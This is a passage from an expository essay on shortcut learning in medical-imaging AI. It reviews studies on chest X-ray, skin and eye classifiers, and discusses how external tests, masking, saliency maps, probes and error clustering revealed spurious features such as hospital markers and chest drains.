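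Some features are part of the object but shouldn't decide the answer alone. Image networks often rely on texture and largely ignore shape, so they may label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Skin is a real part of an elephant, unlike the grass behind a cow, so it seems more accurate to call the network's rule incomplete than spurious. The network will still fail on unusual pictures, as one that relied on the grass would.

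A model might also detect a real sign of disease that doctors have never noticed. A faithful saliency map would then mark an unfamiliar feature, as it might for a shortcut, so unfamiliarity alone would not distinguish the two. Researchers would need to test whether the feature still accompanies the disease in other settings, and ideally find out why.

A model can use a spurious feature and a relevant one together. Suppose it scores an X-ray 0.9 for a collapsed lung, with a threshold of 0.5, and the score falls to 0.6 when someone edits out a chest drain, the spurious feature. The drain affected the score, but the answer didn't depend on it. If the score had fallen to 0.3 instead, the answer would have depended on the drain, and it would make sense to count the original correct answer as a failure. This test can separate the two cases, but only if someone already suspects the drain.

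### Whether correct answers can expose a shortcut

A critic could accept all of this and still argue that the fault lies in how authors select examples, not in the use of correct answers. Of the 875 films that the drain rule gets right, 400 contain a drain, and a faithful saliency map of any of these would mark it. If an author picked three of the 875 at random, the chance of including at least one film with a drain would be 1 − (475/875)³, or 84%. A fair selection could therefore expose the shortcut without including any errors.

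The critic is right that a correct case can reveal a shortcut, so the second step needs narrowing. A correct output alone is consistent with more than one account of how the model works, but a correct output with a faithful explanation may be consistent with only one. Pathak and colleagues accordingly include saliency maps among the tools for detecting shortcuts.

However, the 84% figure holds only if the map is faithful and the reader recognises the problem. Pathak and colleagues also warn that explanation methods often produce plausible but misleading results. Even a faithful map may be too coarse to help, since a drain lies close to the collapsed lung and a broad patch of colour could cover both. Radiologists also expect drains in patients with collapsed lungs, so a drain in every correctly flagged film might not seem odd. A drain in all 25 false alarms would be much more surprising, and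 a radiologist could notice that without an explanation method.

A fair sample may contain too few errors to reveal such a pattern. If a model is 99% accurate, a random sample of 100 cases will contain one error on average, so researchers who want to explain its errors will usually have to sample them separately.

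## Shortcuts in medical imaging and how they were found

The argument's third step is that errors and successes that rely on shortcuts distinguish between explanations that fit the ordinary successes equally well. Medical imaging is a good place to test this because researchers have documented many shortcuts and usually describe how they found them. The order of events matters because a saliency map that reveals a shortcut nobody suspected is much better evidence for explanation methods than one that marks a feature the researchers were already looking for.

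### Pneumonia films from three institutions

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They used combined X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai to train a neural network to detect pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

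The higher figure was odd because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone. It did better on the mixture because pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai labels (34.2% of films) than in the NIH labels (1.2%). The rates differed partly because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker and partly because its labels included cases where a radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

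A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film would have an AUC of about 0.86 for pneumonia. About 91% of the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other films came from NIH, and the rule's AUC is the average of these two shares if ties count as half. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test films.

A network can only use this rule if it can recognise the hospital. The researchers trained a second network to do that, and it misidentified only 14 of 30,450 test films from NIH and Mount Sinai. Heatmaps of this network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network didn't need the token, because when the researchers divided each NIH film into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95%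 certainty. The clue might lie in the scanner settings or the image compression, which affect the whole picture, and a heatmap reveals little about a clue that is present everywhere. The heatmaps also explained the hospital detector, so they showed how a pneumonia network could recognise the hospital without establishing that it did so.

Zech and colleagues got better evidence by changing the data. They assembled five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two institutions, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The datasets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the institutions.

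| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the same institutions | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the networks did better on films from the hospitals where they were trained and worse on films from Indiana. This is strong evidence that they learned to use the hospital as a shortcut. The errors in Indiana alone could not have shown this, because only 39 Indiana films showed pneumonia and networks trained at a single institution did not do significantly worse there than on films from their own institution.

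A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. When the researchers checked the films by eye, they also noticed that the emergency department's machines stored images with the colours inverted.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, were suspicious of these results because the X-rays of infected patients typically came from one source and those of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources would then match the label.

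One study used the usual method of combining COVID-19 films from journal figures and websites, 408 in this case, with older films from NIH. Networks trained on this collection did well on held-out films from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on films from Valencia in Spain. The Spanish films seemed safer to train on because they all came from one region, but networks trained on them did badly on the first collection.

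A drop like this can have causes other than shortcuts, and the researchers checked several. Simpler networks showed the same drop. Journal figures might also show more obvious disease than ordinary hospital films do, but the gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish films as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They then looked for the shortcuts. Their saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted side markers, arrows, the edges of the picture or the diaphragm. They also trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. These learned to turn COVID-negative films into convincing COVID-positive ones, and the reverse, and their changes show how the two sets of films differ. The networks clouded or cleared the lungs, as they should, but also added or removed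 side markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 detectors reliably assigned the altered films to the opposite class.

DeGrave and colleagues manually swapped the side markers between a film from an infected patient and one from an uninfected patient. The uninfected patient's predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million if the logarithm is natural. The infected patient's fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. This was a single pair of films, so the result shows that a marker can have a huge effect, but not that it usually does.

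Two accounts of the project confirm the order of discovery. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers saw performance drop on new datasets and then set out to identify the shortcuts. The university's own account (Allen School, 2021) adds that they had suspected the training data from the start. It also quotes Janizek on the danger of checking only a few films: "Problems only become clear once you look at many images." Some of the maps did highlight the lungs, so an author could easily have filled a figure with these reassuring examples.

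Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found an even larger gap in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia, using films automatically cropped to the lungs. One version had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on sources it had trained on and 0.38 on new ones, which is worse than guessing. Training it further on a few films from the new sources improved its accuracy there. The researchers then used Grad-CAM to check whether it now relied on signs of disease, but the results were inconclusive.

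### Ink on the skin

One documented shortcut is the ink that surgeons use to mark skin. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) studied a melanoma classifier that was already approved as a medical device in Europe, using images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. The violet ink raised the classifier's melanoma scores, which caused more false alarms on harmless moles. Heatmaps linked the false alarms to the ink.

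The researchers had set out to study the ink, so the maps supported a suspicion they already had. An external test might not have raised it, because doctors at other hospitals also mark moles that worry them.

By 2021, researchers had shown that medical classifiers could rely on the hospital an image came from, film markings and ink. Later studies have tested whether better data, cropping or larger models solve the problem, and have found shortcuts that are harder to see.

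### Better data and the same suspects

Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, retrained ten published designs on 20,515 films from a British national database. Many of the original papers had reported AUCs above 0.90. The retrained models' AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 on 11,204 films from Leeds, which had supplied no training data, and from 0.59 to 0.71 on 852 films from Granada, Spain.

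The best model, Xception Net, had an AUC of 0.75 on held-out films from the training hospitals and 0.78 in Leeds, so it passed its external test within Britain. Grad-CAM saliency maps highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but a finer-grained method also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and text. Very sick patients are more likely to have tubes and wires in any hospital, which may be why this external test didn't reveal them as shortcuts.

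Harkness and colleagues present the devices only as a possible shortcut, since they did not edit the devices out of the images to see whether the output changed. They also describe maps only for correct positive predictions. Devices highlighted in false alarms would have been stronger evidence, as with chest drains in healthy lungs.

The researchers counted Xception Net's errors by group but did not map them. In Granada, the model missed 99% of infected patients whose films looked normal to radiologists, about 94% of mild cases, 70% of moderate cases and 33% of severe ones. A shortcut isn't needed to explain this pattern, since a model can't find signs of disease that aren't there. But the false alarms suggested a shortcut, because they were more common on films taken from front to back, which hospitals use for patients too ill to stand in the normal position. These made up 83% of the COVID-19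 films in the training data and 65% of the others, so the model may have learned to associate the view with the disease. The maps fit this explanation, because the edges of the heart look different in the two views.

People often crop chest X-rays to the lungs to try to remove shortcuts. When Harkness and colleagues did this with the three best models, the models performed slightly worse in Leeds. They suggest that cropping had removed useful shortcuts such as text, though they did not test this separately. Cropping also left in the tubes and wires that cross the chest. Preparing the images can also create shortcuts. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification* concludes that removing the skull from brain scans led the network to use cues that the removal had introduced.

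### Films without lungs

A more drastic test is to remove the part of the image that a doctor would need. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset. They trained separate networks on whole X-rays, X-rays with the lungs blacked out, and X-rays with everything except the lungs blacked out. They made two versions of each kind of masked X-ray, one following the outline of the lungs and the other using a rectangle around them.

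The networks could detect lung disease from images in which the lungs were hidden. For fluid around the lungs, every network had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.93 on the type of image it was trained on. For pneumonia, the network trained without the area inside the rectangle still had an AUC of 0.74. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, the patient's sex and the angle of the film had an AUC of 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia, so these facts alone could not account for the networks' results.

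Networks trained on whole films also did better on films with the lungs removed than on films with only the lungs. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because lungs cut out along their outline are unlike anything in those networks' training data. Performance rose sharply when the researchers showed a whole rectangle around the lungs instead.

Another innocent explanation is that some real signs of fluid might have survived the masking, because fluid collects in the space around the lungs. Sourget and colleagues tested this by asking a radiology resident to diagnose masked films. The resident found only 2 of the 35 conditions present in films without lungs, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which the mask had left visible. The networks were therefore using information that this resident could not.

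It might still have been a real sign of disease that doctors overlook. But on films from NIH, the networks trained without the rectangle around the lungs scored only 0.58 for fluid and 0.52 for pneumonia, so whatever they had learned was of little use there. (Networks trained on lungs alone did about as badly, so poor performance elsewhere doesn't prove that a network relied on a shortcut.)

The researchers then made saliency maps with SHAP, a method that covers parts of a picture and estimates how much each part contributes to the output. One map for enlarged hearts highlighted both the heart and a pacemaker. Pacemakers are more common in people with heart trouble but don't enlarge the heart, so this shortcut is easy to understand. Other maps highlighted the edges of the film for no apparent reason. SHAP might also miss shortcuts that are spread across the whole picture, such as scanner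 noise.

In one case from the same study, both the scores and the map looked reassuring. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors diagnose it partly by comparing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the cup, a hollow at the disc's centre. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

On 1,345 eye photographs, networks given only the optic disc detected glaucoma with an AUC of 0.78, while networks given everything except the disc scored 0.58, or 0.44 with a rectangular mask. This is what one would expect if the networks used the right evidence, and SHAP also highlighted the disc, along with the edge of the eye. The researchers then took the network trained on cut-out discs and slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma photographs but not the healthy ones. The AUC rose to 1.0, which suggests that the network was using the size of the visible area to detect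 glaucoma.

Enlarging the cut-out added no new damage to the nerve, so the network must have been responding to the larger size or to the extra ring of tissue. A heatmap could not have revealed this, because the network was using the wrong property of the right region. The result is good evidence that disc size can serve as a shortcut. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary glaucoma classifier relies on disc size, because the researchers did not run this test on the network trained on whole photographs.

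### Adding a disease to a healthy film

Researchers can now make much more realistic changes to an image. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that takes a real chest film and a written request, such as a mass in the upper right lung, and produces a film of the same patient with that disease. Two radiologists examined 800 of these films and found 93% realistic. Six of the eight diseases appeared in 89–99% of the films meant to show them. The researchers dropped the other two, which appeared less reliably.

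They used the tool to test four existing models that each look for many diseases at once:

1. Take a film in which radiologists had found nothing wrong.
2. Add one disease.
3. Record how the model's scores for the other diseases change, measured in percentiles.

When the researchers added one disease to an image, all four models also raised their scores for diseases that had not been added. Even Ark+, which relied on such shortcuts least, raised its scores for every other disease by 20 to 58 percentiles when the added disease was a lung mass. Yet Ark+ scores very well on ordinary tests, with an AUC of 0.93 for enlarged hearts on PadChest. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models treat any sign of serious illness as evidence for other illnesses. This kind of shortcut would be hard to spot on a saliency map, because the highlighted region contains a real disease. The researchers' maps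 for one of the models highlighted the added disease, not the place where the predicted one would normally appear.

Some of the extra predictions may have been correct, because radiologists found an enlarged heart in 35–50% of films to which the tool was meant to add some other disease, and in 92% of those to which it added fluid in the lungs. The tool may also make changes that people can't see. But neither possibility easily explains why adding fluid to the lungs would change a model's prediction of a hernia.

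The researchers also trained a new model on a mixture of real and edited films. Its AUC for fluid in the lungs was 0.901 on NIH films and 0.762 on films from Stanford, compared with 0.766 and 0.702 for an existing model trained on NIH films alone. The new model mostly avoided the existing model's error of reporting diseases that weren't there, but it tended to miss a second disease when one was already present. It had learned this milder shortcut presumably because each edited film in its training had just one added disease.

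### Probing the layers of MedCLIP

Researchers can also look for shortcuts inside a network. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. They attached 17 probes to successive layers of its image network. Each probe is a simple classifier trained to make the diagnosis from one layer's output, so comparing the probes shows roughly where in the network the useful information becomes available.

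The final probe for collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.839 overall, 0.840 on films with chest drains and 0.812 on those without. Earlier researchers had found a much larger gap in another network. The probes' confidence, measured as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, stayed low until the thirteenth of 16 layer blocks and then rose. Other researchers had seen a similar late rise when they planted small objects, such as coloured squares, in images as artificial shortcuts. Pedersen and colleagues therefore see the pattern as a sign that MedCLIP relies on drains.

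The evidence for this is thin. Confidence also rose for collapsed lungs without drains, where a drain can't be the reason. Among healthy lungs, confidence was higher when a drain was present, but the measure doesn't distinguish a confident right answer from a confident wrong one. The drain labels were also poor. The researchers looked at five standout images, and three labelled as having no drain had one.

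The researchers also looked for signs of the scanner's make in PadChest. Confidence rose early, which fits a clue spread over the whole image. But only 82 of the 21,770 test films showed a collapsed lung, and only four of those came from one of the two manufacturers. Films from that manufacturer also had a letter "R" in the corner, so the researchers could not tell which clue was responsible.

*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines many such tests in one program, which checks whether a network's internal data reveal attributes that the user names, such as a patient's sex, age or race. The paper compared 13 methods, and three of them reported a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none. Of the other ten, between three and five detected the patient's sex in each of seven networks. Like the hospital detector of 2018, these tests show that a network could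 use an attribute, but not whether it does.

### What exposed each shortcut first

| Case | Apparent performance | Spurious feature | What exposed it first | What explanation methods added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (Zech and colleagues) | AUC 0.931 | Hospital | External test | Located side markers in a separate hospital detector |
| COVID-19 (DeGrave and colleagues) | High on held-out films | Source of the film | External test, after suspicion about the data | Located markers, edges and shoulder position |
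| COVID-19 (Ben Ahmed and colleagues) | AUC 1.00 | Source of the film | External test | Inconclusive |
| Melanoma (Winkler and colleagues) | Approved as a medical device | Surgical ink | Direct test of the ink | Linked ink to false alarms |
| COVID-19 (Harkness and colleagues) | AUC 0.78 in Leeds | Devices and text (possible) | Saliency maps | Pointed to known suspects |
| Chest disease (Sourget and colleagues) | AUC 0.85–0.93 for fluid | Features outside the lungs | Masking | Located a pacemaker and film edges |
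| Glaucoma (Sourget and colleagues) | AUC 0.78 from the disc alone | Size of the disc | Changing the mask | Looked reassuring |
| Chest disease (Cooke and colleagues) | AUC up to 0.93 on PadChest for enlarged hearts | Other diseases | Adding a disease | Supported the result |
| Collapsed lung (Pedersen and colleagues) | AUC 0.839 | Chest drains (possible) | Probes | Weak support for a known suspect |

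Explanation methods did not provide the first evidence of an unsuspected shortcut in any of these nine cases. An external test exposed the shortcut in three cases, and a deliberate test of part of the image exposed it in four. In five of those seven, explanations located or supported what the other test had found. In the other two of those seven, they were inconclusive or falsely reassuring. Explanation methods came first in the last two of the nine cases, but both times the researchers were checking for kinds of shortcut that others had already described, and neither case is conclusive.

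That count slightly understates the usefulness of saliency maps. DeGrave and colleagues knew that something about the source of the films was helping their networks, but the maps led them to the patients' shoulders, which sat higher in the picture in COVID-19 films. They then moved the shoulders in an uninfected patient's film to the top corners, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose. The pacemaker is a similar case, though nobody tested it by editing it out. Finding the particular feature helps anyone who wants to fix the data, even if they already know that something is wrong.

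The nine published cases are also not a random sample. An engineer who notices a strange heatmap while building a model may fix the problem and never publish it, which would make explanation methods look worse than they are. On the other hand, nobody can count the shortcuts that every method missed, and omitting those would make the methods look better than they are. Controlled experiments, in which researchers plant a shortcut and see whether a method reveals it, avoid both problems.

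These cases give the third step qualified support. Errors on new data showed that a network's success on its original data had been poorly explained, but they rarely showed the right explanation. A network's errors on films from Indiana could have meant that it relied on recognising hospitals, or that it had trouble with Indiana's scanners or labels. Zech and colleagues settled the question by varying how strongly the hospital was linked to the diagnosis, much as Pfungst had varied what Clever Hans could see.

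Some of the performance that networks maintained in DeGrave and colleagues' external test might also have come from shortcuts, because networks could recognise a patient's sex and the angle of the film at new hospitals too. Testing for a particular feature, such as ink, avoids this problem, but researchers must first suspect that feature. Masking only requires them to know where the disease should be visible, which may be why it revealed a problem in PadChest before anyone could identify the cause.

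## Groups of cases on which a model fails

Researchers who don't yet suspect a particular shortcut can start from the model's errors and look for an error group, which is a set of similar cases on which the model does much worse than its average.

A good average can hide a group of cases on which a model fails. Sensitivity, for example, weights each subtype of a disease by how common it is. If one subtype makes up 5% of cases, a model can miss every patient who has it and still reach a sensitivity of 95%. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this problem hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different, and unless someone has labelled them separately, nobody will see that the model does badly on one of them. They add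 that serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, so failures on a small group of patients may account for much of the harm.

### Three ways to look for error groups

One approach is for a radiologist to list in advance the kinds of case that matter, label the test films by kind, and measure the model's performance on each. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a network that detects hip fractures. Its sensitivity was 98.1% overall but only 90.0% on subtle fractures, which made up 38 of the 643 fractures and so barely affected the average.

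One network sorts X-rays of the arm, from shoulder to fingers, into normal and abnormal. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for films showing metal implants and 0.76 for films showing worn joints. The labels may partly explain the low score for worn joints, because only 60% of those films were labelled "abnormal". Labelling subtypes in advance can reveal problems like this, but it takes a lot of expert time and covers only the subtypes that somebody thought to list.

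Reviewing errors by hand requires no such list. An expert looks through the cases the model got wrong and tries to spot what they have in common. This takes less work, but the expert may not notice the pattern, especially if the group is rare.

The remaining approach is to cluster similar cases automatically and check which clusters contain many errors. Researchers can also cluster saliency maps instead of the cases. A person still has to work out what the cases in a cluster share.

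### Collapsed lungs with and without drains

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the best-known group of errors by hand. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the network missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was present. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. As in the invented drain example, the model did worse on untreated patients.

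The gap doesn't prove that the network relied on drains, since undrained collapses may also be smaller and harder to see. Later studies make size a less likely explanation. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) compared only small collapses, using simple classifiers trained on the outputs of several large pretrained models. Most of the classifiers did well when a drain was present, but none did better than guessing when it wasn't. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet, a widely used chest X-ray network, did poorly on undrained collapses of every size.

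Better training data can reduce a model's reliance on chest tubes when it detects a collapsed lung. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, algorithms trained only on public data had AUCs of at most 0.778 and depended heavily on the tubes. An algorithm trained on fewer X-rays, some with the edge of the collapsed lung marked by hand, had an AUC of 0.877 and was affected significantly less by the tubes.

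### Clustering step by step

Chest X-ray classifiers often perform differently on men and women, even when trained on equal numbers of each. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, used clustering to look for the reason:

1. Run each film through the classifier and keep the numbers it computes just before its final layer. Films that the classifier processes similarly will have similar numbers.
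2. Compress these to 128 numbers per film, using an extra layer trained on the same diagnosis so that it keeps what matters to the prediction.
3. Cluster the films, treating those with the disease separately from those without it. The method, a Gaussian mixture model, treats the data as overlapping clouds of points and estimates the centre and shape of each. A statistical criterion sets the number of clouds by weighing a closer fit against added complexity.
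4. Give each cluster a Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of disease and y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise. A collapsed lung that the model rates at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and one that it rates at 0.2 adds 0.64.
5. Resample each cluster many times to see how much its score could vary by chance. The worst cluster is the one whose score is highest even on an optimistic estimate, which guards against picking a small cluster that was merely unlucky.

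A person then compares the worst cluster with the best one.

For collapsed lungs, the clusters differed in how many films showed a drain. The classifier also predicted a collapsed lung with more confidence when a drain was present, in both sexes and whether or not the lung had collapsed. This matters for the gap between men and women because, in Stanford's CheXpert dataset, 23.0% of the men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. A model that relies on drains will therefore tend to raise more false alarms for men.

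Olesen and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of test films. The AUCs for men and women differed significantly with the natural mix, but not when drains were made equally common in both sexes. This is good evidence that drains caused much of the gap, though a small difference may remain and the clusters also differed in the patients' other diseases.

The same method suggested a shortcut that the researchers believe was previously unknown. It concerned atelectasis, a condition in which part of the lung loses its air. They labelled 100 films from each of the best and worst clusters by whether they showed the wires of a heart monitor:

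| Patients | Worst cluster | Best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 50% had wires | 99% had wires |
| Without atelectasis | 95% had wires | 10% had wires |

The pattern of errors is consistent with the model treating wires as a sign of disease. The evidence is only a correlation, because the researchers did not edit the wires out to see whether the output changed. Still, comparing errors with successes gave them a useful lead without a saliency map.

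Clustering doesn't always work this well. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simpler version in 2019. The clusters differed clearly for collapsed lungs, where 17% of the films in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. But for the arm X-rays, metal implants were about equally common in both clusters, so a reviewer who saw only the clusters would probably not have noticed that implants mattered.

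### Groups that are hard to explain

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) applied clustering to a network that detects enlarged hearts, using 223,228 chest X-rays. The network's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across 15 clusters, but only from 0.80 to 0.94 across 17 groups based on recorded information such as age, sex and race.

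This comparison makes the clustering look somewhat better than it is. The method used the network's predictions to form the clusters, and the worst cluster contained almost only films that the network had classified as positive. Its accuracy of 0.61 is the share of those films that showed an enlarged heart. A group formed in this way will have high sensitivity and low specificity almost by definition, whatever the patients have in common.

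Other clusters were more informative. In one, which contained many heavy men, the network detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts. The second-worst cluster contained many films with pacemakers. Retraining the network to do better on that cluster raised its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on films with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%, although only 200 test films had pacemaker labels.

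Some clusters had no clear explanation. Two clusters with similar recorded information differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity. Bissoto and colleagues argue that even an unexplained error group is useful, because a hospital can send films in that group to a specialist while experts look for the cause.

The cause of the failures may also be something people can't easily see. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue that networks learn to ignore technical differences between images, so clusters based on a network's internal values may miss those differences. They used image frequencies instead. Any image can be broken down into wave patterns, where low frequencies capture broad changes in brightness and high frequencies capture fine detail and noise. They measured the strength of each frequency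 in each X-ray and clustered X-rays whose frequency profiles had similar shapes.

The network's AUC for fluid around the lungs in the NIH films was 0.835 overall. It was between 0.824 and 0.863 in every group defined by age, sex or the angle of the film, but only 0.645 in the worst group defined by frequency. Neither the patients' characteristics nor the visible content of the films readily explained the drop.

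The researchers had formed that group, however, by merging all the clusters with fewer than ten films, so its films had unusual profiles but not necessarily the same fault. In two of nine tests on outside data, AUC on these films was higher than average. Better evidence for the general idea comes from a comparison with random groups of the same sizes and proportions of sick patients. AUC consistently varied more between the frequency clusters than between the random groups, sometimes nearly twice as much.

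### Models that miss a whole diagnosis

An error group can also be an entire disease, and reporting results separately for each disease may be enough to find it. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested models that give written answers to written questions about images. They asked 6,048 yes-or-no questions about seven findings on chest X-rays, using 432 X-rays that showed each finding and 432 that didn't.

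Two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, detected none of the 432 collapsed lungs, while MedGemma detected 38% of them and Lingshu 67%. Poor labels do not explain the failure, because the first two models also detected none of 432 collapsed lungs that radiologists had outlined in another dataset, including the 144 largest.

Both models were right only 52–53% of the time overall, and guessing would give 50%, so their averages were not very misleading. MedGemma's average was more misleading. It had the highest overall accuracy, at 69.8%, but it missed most collapsed lungs and wrongly reported atelectasis in 68% of the films without it.

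The models' written explanations did not indicate that their answers were wrong. For example, Qwen2.5-VL would describe what a collapsed lung looks like and then state that the film didn't show it. Yet when Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each failing model, the classifiers partly distinguished the radiologist-confirmed cases from the rest, with AUCs of 0.716 and 0.746. The models therefore contained some information about the collapsed lung, but it did not change their answers.

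### The hip fracture audit

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) compared the hip fracture network mentioned earlier with five radiologists on 200 hips with fractures and 200 without. The network's AUC was 0.994, and the radiologists' was 0.969. The scoring put the radiologists at a slight disadvantage because it counted "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as a negative answer. Their AUC rose to 0.985 when those answers were counted as positive.

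The network made ten errors on the 400 films, missing nine fractures and raising one false alarm. The researchers first checked groups they had defined in advance, by age, sex and type of fracture, and found nothing worrying. The lowest AUC was 0.964, for subtle fractures, of which there were only nine.

A radiologist then reviewed all ten errors, using the films and their Grad-CAM saliency maps. Bones changed by disease seemed unusually common among them. To check, the team went back through the 400 films and found six with such bones. Some showed Paget's disease, which disrupts bone renewal, and others showed a severely deformed hip joint. The network was wrong on three of the six (50%), compared with 2.5% of all films. This group did not appear in the list of fracture types because the list covered the fracture and not the condition of the bone around it.

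With only six cases, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings may not be statistically reliable, and say that an audit is meant to discover possible problems. A hospital could reasonably have a doctor check films of diseased bones even without a precise error rate.

The saliency maps mainly helped explain a different error. They tended to highlight the inner edge of the neck of the thigh bone, which forms part of a curve that radiologists also check for breaks. They rarely highlighted the outer edge, even when a fracture clearly ran through it and the network gave the right answer. One of the missed fractures was badly displaced and should have been easy to see, but the displaced pieces lined up into what looked like an unbroken inner curve. The network may have relied on that curve and ignored the obvious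 break on the other side. This hypothesis is sensible, but the researchers point out that a single error is little to go on.

The most serious problem appeared in an external test on 81 films from Stanford. The AUC of 0.980 was not significantly lower than before. But at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, where the network was developed, sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, so the network missed ten of the 40 fractures. It gave the fractures lower scores but still ranked nearly all of them above the healthy hips, which kept the AUC high.

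The researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 to bring sensitivity back above 95%, which left specificity at 87.8%. They chose the new threshold on the same 81 films, so it might do worse on new ones. They concluded that the network would be unusable at Stanford with its original threshold. Reviewing the Adelaide errors, with or without saliency maps, could not have revealed this.

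### Why errors need comparing with successes

The finding about diseased bones was convincing partly because the team checked all 400 films, including the ones the network got right. Researchers often skip this step. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) looked at ten papers that analysed the errors of language-processing models. Each paper used a sample of 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the model's total.

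Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 X-rays, and saliency maps highlight a side marker in 60 of them. This looks like strong evidence that markers cause errors. But suppose the maps also highlight the marker in 540 of the 900 correct cases:

| | Errors | Correct answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker highlighted | 60 | 540 | 10% |
| Marker not highlighted | 40 | 360 | 10% |

The error rate is the same whether or not the maps highlight the marker, so the highlighting doesn't help explain why the model got some films wrong and others right. If the maps had highlighted the marker in only 90 of the correct cases, the error rate would have been 40% with the marker highlighted and less than 5% without, and the marker would be worth investigating.

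A marker that appears equally often in failures and correct cases isn't necessarily harmless, because the model might be using it as a shortcut in both. Researchers would have to edit the marker out to see whether the answers changed. It also helps to compare missed diseases with detected ones, and false alarms with correct results for healthy patients. A chest drain makes the model less likely to miss a collapsed lung but more likely to raise a false alarm, so the two effects can partly cancel out if researchers group all the errors together.

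Wu and colleagues studied a model that answers questions by picking a phrase from a passage. Several experts believed that it was easily distracted by other names or numbers of the right type, such as a second person's name in a "who" question. The researchers found 192 errors that fitted this description. But the model was exactly right on 79% of the questions with such a distraction in the passage, almost the same as the 80% for all questions whose answer was a name, number or similar item. The questions with distractions were therefore not a group on which the model failed unusually often.

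They may still have caused individual errors. When the researchers replaced the wrongly chosen phrase with a meaningless symbol, the model switched to the correct answer in 48% of the 192 cases. Some switching was to be expected because the edit removed the answer the model had picked.

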